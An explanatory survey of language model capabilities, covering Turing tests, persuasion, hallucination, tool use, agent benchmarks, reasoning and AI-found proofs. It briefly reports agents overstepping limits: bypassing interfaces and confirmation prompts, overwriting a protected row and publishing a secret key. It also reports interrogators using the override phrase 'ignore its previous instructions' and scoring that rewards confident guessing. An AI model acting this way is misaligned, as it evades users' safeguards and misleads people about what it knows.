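Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators did better when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. A witness's ignorance was a fairly good sign that it was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a person, which is different from measuring intelligence.

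Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested whether the result would hold in Finnish. They had publicly predicted that it wouldn't, because Finnish has less text for models to learn from and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions from a description of the experiment, rather than writing a persona for it, and added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

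Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed. But the sample is small, and the result is compatible with judges being able to identify the human about two times in three. Judges who relied on language did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but the model could produce it too. Those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better.

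These results apply to text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that, in a test of spoken conversation, human judges correctly classified 73% of dialogues, including 84% of those between a person and a machine.

### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive a model's text is to its readers. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

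Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversation, and AI moved it 8.2 points more than they did. Elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI beat them by 4.6. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI also beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points.

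For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have said in their place. The AI's lead was still 4.1 points, and it disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second.

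The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive each group was. This suggests that AI was more persuasive because it supplied more material, and there is little evidence that it chose words better. The human experts might also do better face to face, where no one can give a 300-word reply every second.

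In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

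False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had been inaccurate. A model's success at persuading people in conversation is therefore weak evidence that its statements are true.

### True statements

Under plain accuracy scoring, a model that says it doesn't know scores the same as one that invents a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that scores a wrong answer below a refusal to guess. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one question, which asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model to say so if it does not know.

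*KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts answers into those that match the facts about a subject, those that contain invented facts, and those in which the model declines to answer. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama declined far more often, so it invented facts in only 30% of its answers, compared with almost 59% for Gemma. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero, Llama gets about 9 points per hundred questions and Gemma about −20.

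Declining too often makes a model less useful. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Newer models have since surpassed both, so these figures illustrate the trade-off better than they describe the error rates of the strongest systems of late 2026.

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why models confidently state falsehoods. They asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

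Their explanation begins with pretraining. Suppose a model had to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. It could learn to spot spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't judge a date it has never seen. A model that generates statements faces the same difficulty, since it has to avoid all the invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

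error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is invalid. The misclassification rate is how often the model is wrong when used to classify statements from an equal mix of valid and invalid ones. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and invalid statements, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. For a birthday the model has never seen, 364 dates are wrong and one is right, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If the model classifies such dates no better than chance, the misclassification rate is one half and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

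A related result links a base model's errors to facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Instruction training could still teach a model to avoid these mistakes by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rules discourage that answer. Under a rule that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, if a model has a 20% chance of getting a date right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.6 points on average, and declining becomes the better choice. They therefore propose changing how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, since adding a few tests for invented facts would leave the incentive to guess in place.

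Human feedback may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so the reward model learns to favour confidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, though the proof does not establish how often a model must be wrong on ordinary questions. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can estimate their own uncertainty reasonably well in some tests.

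### Understanding

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language, the words and their order, cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns things outside the text, such as a cup of coffee. They conclude that a model trained only to predict text has nothing from which to learn those intentions, because its training data contains only form.

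They illustrate this with a hypothetical octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But it has never seen anything on land, so when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

The strongest reply is that text contains evidence about the world that produced it. People write about making coffee because they have done it. Recipes, complaints about bitter coffee and chemistry textbooks all reflect the same facts, and a model that captures how those facts are related can predict what happens when someone uses the wrong grind, even if no text describes that case. On this view, part of the meaning of "coffee" is its relation to concepts such as heat and bitterness, which a model can learn from text.

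Bender and Koller can answer that relations among words don't connect any of them to actual coffee. The disagreement is then about whether understanding requires some contact with the world besides text, or whether other people's writing provides enough. The claim that language needs a body is stronger, since a camera might provide that contact without a body.

The argument is also limited to systems trained only to predict text, which is how Bender and Koller define a language model. Many current assistants also learn from images and from people's judgments of their answers, so the conclusion does not automatically extend to them. This extra training may or may not supply what Bender and Koller think is missing.

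The dispute affects only the claim that models understand language. Grammar scores, Turing test verdicts and the accuracy of a birthday stated by a model do not depend on which side is right. Such tests can still provide evidence in the dispute because, according to the octopus story, a system without understanding will fail when a situation is unfamiliar enough. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. They also argue that critics who dismiss fluent conversation as surface mimicry underestimate the competence it requires.

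## Tool use

A language model on its own can explain how to order coffee beans but cannot order them. In tool use, the model writes a request, other software executes it, and the result returns to the model's context. The context is all the text and images the model takes in before producing the next token. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) treat "function calling" as another name for tool use. The tools are often APIs (application programming interfaces), sets of commands through which one program can use another.

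### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a harness connects a model to a coffee shop's ordering software. The developer first writes a description of each tool. The description of `place_order` gives the tool's purpose and its arguments, the details it needs to run: a product code, a quantity, a delivery date and a grind, which must be "whole", "coarse" or "fine". A second tool, `find_order`, looks up existing orders. The harness puts both descriptions into the context, followed by the host's request for a bag of decaf for a French press by Friday.

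The model now has to choose between calling a tool, answering in words and asking the host a question. It produces tokens just as it does when it writes a recipe, but further training has made a tool call the likely continuation when a tool fits the request. It writes:

`place_order(product="decaf-250g", quantity=1, grind="medium-coarse", deliver_by="Friday")`

The harness recognises the call, pauses the model and passes the request to the shop. The shop has no "medium-coarse" setting, so it returns an error that lists the three permitted grinds. The harness adds the error to the context and runs the model again. The model then corrects the argument to `grind="coarse"` and repeats the call. The shop returns an order number and a delivery date of Thursday, and the model either reports this to the host or moves on to its next task.

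This repair is easy because the error message gives the cause. A connection that breaks before the shop replies is harder to handle, because the order may or may not exist and repeating the call may buy two bags. The model should call `find_order` before retrying. The worst case is a call that works but has the wrong content. If the model orders finely ground beans, the shop accepts the order and returns no error, so the model can detect the mistake only by comparing the order with the host's request.

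Developers can prevent some errors by having the software set the probability of any token that would break the tool's format to zero while the model writes a call. The model then cannot omit a bracket. If the tool accepts three grind settings, the model also cannot enter a fourth, but it can still choose the wrong one of the three.

### Borderline cases

In many assistants, software searches a company's documents for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the context before the model writes anything. This isn't tool use under the definition above, because the model didn't request the search, but it would be if the model wrote the queries. When software runs the search automatically, the model can't improve a poor query or search again after reading the first results.

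A model that writes a script for the host to run has produced only language. But if the harness runs the script and returns the output, the software that runs the code is the tool and the script is its argument. One script can check the price of decaf in fifty shops, which might otherwise take fifty calls, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how much an agent has done. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compares separate tool calls and scripts as alternative designs for the same set of tools.

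An agent can also operate a computer by looking at the screen. The harness supplies a screenshot, the model writes a request such as `click(640, 212)`, other software makes the click, and the harness returns a new screenshot. This meets the definition of tool use, but it differs from using an API because no developer has described what each button does, so the model has to work that out from the picture. A click in the wrong place also usually produces no error message. Some agents, such as the one in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), can click, type and drag, and can also give the operating system written commands. A harness can also present a robot's skills, such as picking up a cup, as tools.

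### From WebGPT to a common protocol

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was an early language model trained to use a tool. It answered questions using a text-only web browser, which it controlled with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. It learned from recordings of people doing the same task and from human judgments of its answers. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

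In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues showed that a large model could use tools without such training, after reading a few worked examples. In their method, ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model cycles through a written thought, an action and an observation. For the coffee errand, the model might first write that it needs to know which grind suits a French press. It then runs a search (the action), gets back a passage (the observation), and bases its next thought on that passage. ReAct's success rate was higher than that of methods trained specifically for each environment, by 34 percentage points in a text game of household chores and 10 points in a simulated online shop. Many current agents run a version of this loop.

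With Toolformer, published in February 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta had a model produce its own training examples. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and software executed them. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the words after it easier to predict. Take the sentence "Twelve bags at £7.50 each cost £90." A calculator call just before "£90" returns 90, which makes the ending easy to predict. They kept a call if

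*L*(without) − *L*(with) ≥ *t*

*L*(with) is the model's prediction error on the following words, given the call and its result. *L*(without) is its error with no call or with a call but no result, whichever is lower, and *t* is a threshold the researchers chose. They then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in.

OpenAI added function calling to its API in June 2023, with models trained to produce structured calls, and other developers followed. Each application still needed its own connection to each tool. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common standard. The owner of a service sets up an MCP server, which may offer many tools, and any agent that follows the protocol can use them. For 10 applications and 20 services, developers write 30 connections instead of 200. As *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) explains, the agent can fetch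 the server's list of tools at the start of each session, so the model may have to use tools whose descriptions it has never seen before.

### Single calls

The simplest test is whether a model can turn one request into one correct function call. Patil and colleagues' benchmark covers thousands of functions. Its checker examines the structure of each call instead of executing it, which avoids the need to keep thousands of services running. It can confirm that the function and arguments are right, but not that the model could handle the result the function returned. In early results, the best models did very well on one-off calls but made more mistakes when they had to remember earlier information or manage a long conversation.

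The benchmark has since given more weight to those harder tasks. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks scores, the fourth version gives 40% of the total to agentic tasks such as web search and memory and 30% to exchanges with several turns. Two sets of ordinary function calls count for 10% each, and the last 10% tests whether the model avoids calling a function when none is relevant.

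The best score on the page in October 2026 was 77.5. A model that scored 77.5 overall and 95% on the three easier groups would average 70% on the rest. LLM Reference doesn't list the harness or evaluator for the top score, so the score is only a rough guide to what current models can do.

### Conversations governed by rules

Besides making correct tool calls, a customer-service agent has to find out what the customer wants and follow the company's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates this with a second language model that plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the state it should be in, so an agent that promises a refund without issuing one fails. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each designed to have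 a single correct outcome under the policy.

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight of eight attempts succeed is 0.9^8, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding on all eight, an agent needs a success rate of about 98.7% per attempt.

Two agents with the same average success rate of 90% can differ in how their failures are spread across tasks. Pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all eight attempts, is 43% if every task is equally hard for the agent, but 90% if it always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest. Testers therefore have to repeat the tasks to measure pass^8.

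OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those scores are more than two years old and don't describe current models. The kinds of failure Rabanser and colleagues list for this benchmark are still useful to look for: giving false information, breaking the policy, leaving a transaction unfinished and misunderstanding what the customer wants.

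Later versions are harder. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer can use tools too, as in real technical support, where the agent may need the customer to change a phone setting. In τ-Knowledge, the agent works for a bank and must find the relevant rule among about 700 internal documents before it can act. *FraudBench* (2026) reports that even strong reasoning models have low success rates on τ-Knowledge, and points out that these benchmarks reward completing a legitimate customer's request. In FraudBench's own tests, the caller is trying to trick the bank and the correct response may be to refuse or to pass the case to a person, so an agent that learned always to satisfy the customer would do badly.

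### Choosing among many tools

The coffee agent had two tools, but a company's agent may have hundreds. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 tasks built on 36 real MCP servers, which have 220 tools in total. Each task also includes plausible but unnecessary tools, because earlier work had identified difficulty finding the right tool as a main cause of failure. Using real servers matters because a simulated server may return neater results than the service it imitates.

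Another benchmark, MCPAgentBench, draws on 20,000 tools and also includes irrelevant ones. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that selecting tools efficiently was a major bottleneck on this benchmark. Selection is difficult partly because every tool description takes up space in the context. One remedy is to give the model a tool for finding other tools, so that it loads a description only when it needs one. Techzine's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4* reports that this cut token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy in a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks across 36 MCP servers.

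AI systems have recently improved quickly at office workflows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, of 17.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 31.4% for its successor Fable 5.1 and 41.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gave scores of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so even the best of these models failed nearly half the benchmark.

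### Operating a computer

The original OSWorld benchmark tests whether an agent can do short tasks on a desktop computer, most of them in one or two applications. The median task takes a person about two minutes. Techzine reports that on a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 75.0%, compared with a human baseline of 72.4%. By August the leading agent had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

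*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) argues that such scores overstate progress. Its benchmark has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim by following a guide, reading the amounts off receipts, matching them to bank records and finding an employee number in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user, played by another language model, how to resolve it.

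The benchmark has two scoring methods. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent's score on task *i*, *s_i*, runs from 0 to 1 according to which ones it satisfies. As *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out, for *N* tasks:

partial score = 100 × (*s*_1 + *s*_2 + … + *s_N*) / *N*

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *s_i* = 1) / *N*

Suppose an agent finishes two tasks out of ten and satisfies half the requirements of each of the other eight. Its partial score is 60% and its full completion rate is 20%. An agent that satisfies 90% of the requirements of each task has a partial score of 90% and a full completion rate of zero.

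This is the main reason two widely reported results cannot be compared. In June 2026 Yuan and colleagues found that the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, so Astra's lead on that measure is about 18 points rather than 52.

Even those 18 points don't measure the difference between the models. OpenAI used a version of the benchmark released on 8 August, which changed the tasks and the grading, according to Steel.dev, a tracker of published results. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access, of which RSIAgent counts 82. It took Astra's best result at any level of effort and didn't publish how many tasks Astra fully completed.

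| System | Full completion | Partial score | Version of the test | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, all 108 tasks | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 65.7% | August release, offline tasks | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 70.2% | August release, offline tasks | The benchmark's authors, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks | OpenAI |
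| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |

The three systems with results for the August offline tasks can be compared more reliably. Astra leads Opus 5 by only 2.4 points on those tasks.

The best newer figure for full completion is Claude Opus 5's 44.3%, with a partial score of 77.7%, on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as of 23 November 2026. Snorkel AI helped develop the benchmark. The leaderboard also lists full completion of 31.4% for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev identifies the lower figure as Snorkel AI's own run. The higher figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so it is either an average over several runs or a result on fewer tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a similar discrepancy, with 39.3% on the leaderboard and 32.0% in Meta's report.

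Full completion has clearly risen since June, but by how much is uncertain. The increase from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is about 11 points if the lower entry for Opus 5 is right, and about 24 if the higher one is. Less prominent developers have also caught up with the June result. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% for its largest model, and on Snorkel AI's leaderboard MiniMax went from 4.6% with M3 to 26.9% with M3.1 Flash.

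Opus 4.8's winning June run was also expensive, at about $72 per attempted task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per attempted task and completed 13.0% of tasks. The cost per completed task was roughly $350 for Opus 4.8 and $200 for GPT-5.5.

### Which errors remain

Leading models now rarely get the format of a simple tool call wrong, and they have become better at clicking in the right place. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a described item in a screenshot of professional software, OpenAI reports scores of 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yuan and colleagues found that basic clicking and coding did not cause agents' failures on OSWorld 2.0.

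Most of the reported failures came from agents losing track of the task. In a purchasing task, a message in the team chat changed the rules while the agent was reading something else. Claude Opus 4.7 missed an approval in the messages. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. In a visa application, weaker agents submitted the form with financial evidence missing instead of asking the user for it. Agents often submitted work without checking it, and less than 7% of their activity was recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

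Some tasks that are easy for people remained hard for the agents. While an agent was booking a hotel, an advertisement kept moving across the page. The agent saw the button to close it, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. Of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents.

Agents also caused harm that the completion score alone would not show. One published a project with a secret access key still in the files. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio onto a computer that had 398 MB of free space. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by extracting data from inside the browser. This may be harmless when the user only wants the result, but it can also bypass the software's warnings or confirmation prompts.

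These observations come from models that newer ones have replaced. OpenAI claims that Astra asks more useful questions and keeps track of earlier instructions when the user changes direction. On an internal test of safe computer use that OpenAI designed and ran, Astra scored 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%, where lower is better. The most recent full-completion scores suggest that finishing a long job correctly is still difficult, since Opus 5 left more than half the tasks incomplete even in its higher-scoring entry.

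## Multi-step reasoning

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that each depend on earlier ones. A model has to reason to work out how much coffee eight cups need, whereas it can give the boiling point of water from recall alone. If it then orders the coffee, it is also carrying out a task in the world.

Whether a question calls for recall or reasoning depends partly on the model's training. One model may need six steps to solve a puzzle that appeared a hundred times in another's training data. A test of reasoning therefore needs questions whose answers the model could not have memorised, and some of the best evidence comes from previously unsolved problems.

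### One problem with and without steps

Four guests will each drink two 250 ml cups of French press coffee. The recipe uses 60 g of coffee per litre of water, and each gram of grounds soaks up 2 ml of water that never reaches a cup. The shop sells decaf in 125 g bags. How many bags does the host need?

A model that has to answer with a single number may say one, because eight cups make 2 litres, 2 litres need 120 g, and a bag holds 125 g. That answer ignores the water lost in the grounds. Working in steps gives a different result:

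1. Eight cups of 250 ml make 2,000 ml of coffee.
2. Each litre of water needs 60 g of grounds, which soak up 120 ml and leave 880 ml to drink.
3. Filling the cups therefore takes 2,000 / 880, or about 2.27 litres of water.
4. That much water needs 2.27 × 60, or about 136 g of coffee.
5. One bag is too little, so the host needs two.

A typical language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, plus some that grows with the length of the context. If the first token has to be the answer, all five steps must fit into one pass through the network. Writing the steps out spreads the work over many passes, and each written result, such as the 880 ml, becomes input for the next step.

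Early mistakes carry forward too. The chances of getting each step right multiply, as in pass^k, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and never checks its work will complete fifty steps correctly only 8% of the time. Long reasoning therefore depends on noticing and fixing errors as well as avoiding them.

### How models learned to work in steps

Researchers call the reasoning steps a model writes out a chain of thought. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google made the technique widely known in January 2022. They put eight examples with written-out steps before each new question. On a set of school word problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model from 18% to 57% without further training. They also tried having a model write a row of dots before its answer, or the steps after its answer. Neither worked better than asking for the answer directly, so the gain didn't come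 just from producing more tokens.

Earlier models copied the format of worked solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a way to train a model to reason without showing it any worked solutions. OpenAI had released o1 four months earlier but had disclosed little about its training, so DeepSeek-R1 became the documented example of how to train a reasoning model.

The method is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a base model and gave it mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and software scored them. In simplified form, a right answer earns a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the correct layout.) The software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

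advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model tries the coffee problem eight times and gets the right answer, "two bags", twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts then get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training problems therefore have to be near the limit of what the model can do.

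During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew longer, and it began going back to check earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. It also mixed languages, which made its answers hard to read. DeepSeek first trained the released model on several thousand readable examples.

The method works directly only where software can check the answer, which helps explain why models do less well on tasks that need judgement. It also rewards only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches "two bags" through a faulty step gets the full reward, and training reinforces the faulty step along with the rest.

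A trained model can do better still if it spends more computation on each question. It can write a longer chain, or answer many times and take the most common answer. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, voting makes the result worse. With 64 attempts per question, voting raised R1-Zero's competition score from 71.0% to 86.7%. Scores typically level off as thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

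### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems commissioned by the research organisation Epoch AI. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess and can be checked by software. Tier 4, the hardest group, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, after finding errors across the benchmark. In September OpenAI listed these scores on the corrected set: 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

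The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can explain little of the difference. Even if errors had made half the original problems unanswerable, the early score would have been only about 10% of the rest. A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for many of the FrontierMath problems and has had access to solutions, although Epoch held some back. OpenAI also reports its models' best results, as it did for OSWorld 2.0. Access is unlikely to account for the whole rise, since a model from Anthropic, which did not commission the problems, reached 87.8%.

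### Proofs of open problems

In 2026 models began to settle mathematical questions that nobody had answered, unlike FrontierMath problems, whose authors already know the answers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the first fairly famous case to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. By September, OpenAI was reporting progress on prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and with Astra's help it fell to 186.

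Proofs can run to hundreds of pages, so AI companies often publish a second version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one.

OpenAI's largest claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which announced a proof that blow-up can happen, together with a Lean version of the proof.

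Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model that is not publicly available. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the effort to 1 September, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours with Astra. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper itself credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

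In the proof, an outside force, such as stirring, pushes the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official problem allows this, although many mathematicians also wanted to know what happens without a force. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

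The main outside criticism since then concerns the written paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the paper's argument differs from the one in the Lean code. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the code requires five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the code proves the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that a valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying text is correct.

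Lean can accept a proof even when the informal argument it was meant to translate is wrong. In one example, based on a school exercise, Astra was given a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and Astra was asked for the same argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which Lean accepted. In the Navier–Stokes case, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

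In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results, and that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. An independent advisory group recommended how to publish the results, but those recommendations were not a check of their correctness.

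OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it did not release the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who would treat such claims as "unverified" until others can use the model and repeat the results. A Lean proof can show that a result is true but not how much human help produced it, so the mathematics in these manuscripts is better supported than the claim that the model worked independently.

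Outside experts have gone further in checking some later results. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Clay problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which had not yet been released.

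The most thoroughly checked result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved matched the hypothesis as stated in Lean's standard mathematical library, and several proof checkers had accepted the argument.

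In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says that he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and that Claude supplied key later steps, some of which he had not yet mastered. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. Hindustan Times reports that others could not fully check that claim because the paper appeared without a file of numerical data needed for one key step.

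A model that had to get every line right the first time would not be able to write a proof of 17 million lines. Even at 99.99% accuracy per line, about 1,700 lines would be wrong. Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again, so these results show what a model can do with a checker, and often with a mathematician as well. Few other fields have such a checker. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

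### Unfamiliar puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, use puzzles that require little prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Leading models scored below 5% when the test appeared in March 2025. OpenAI now lists scores of 95.0% for Astra and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

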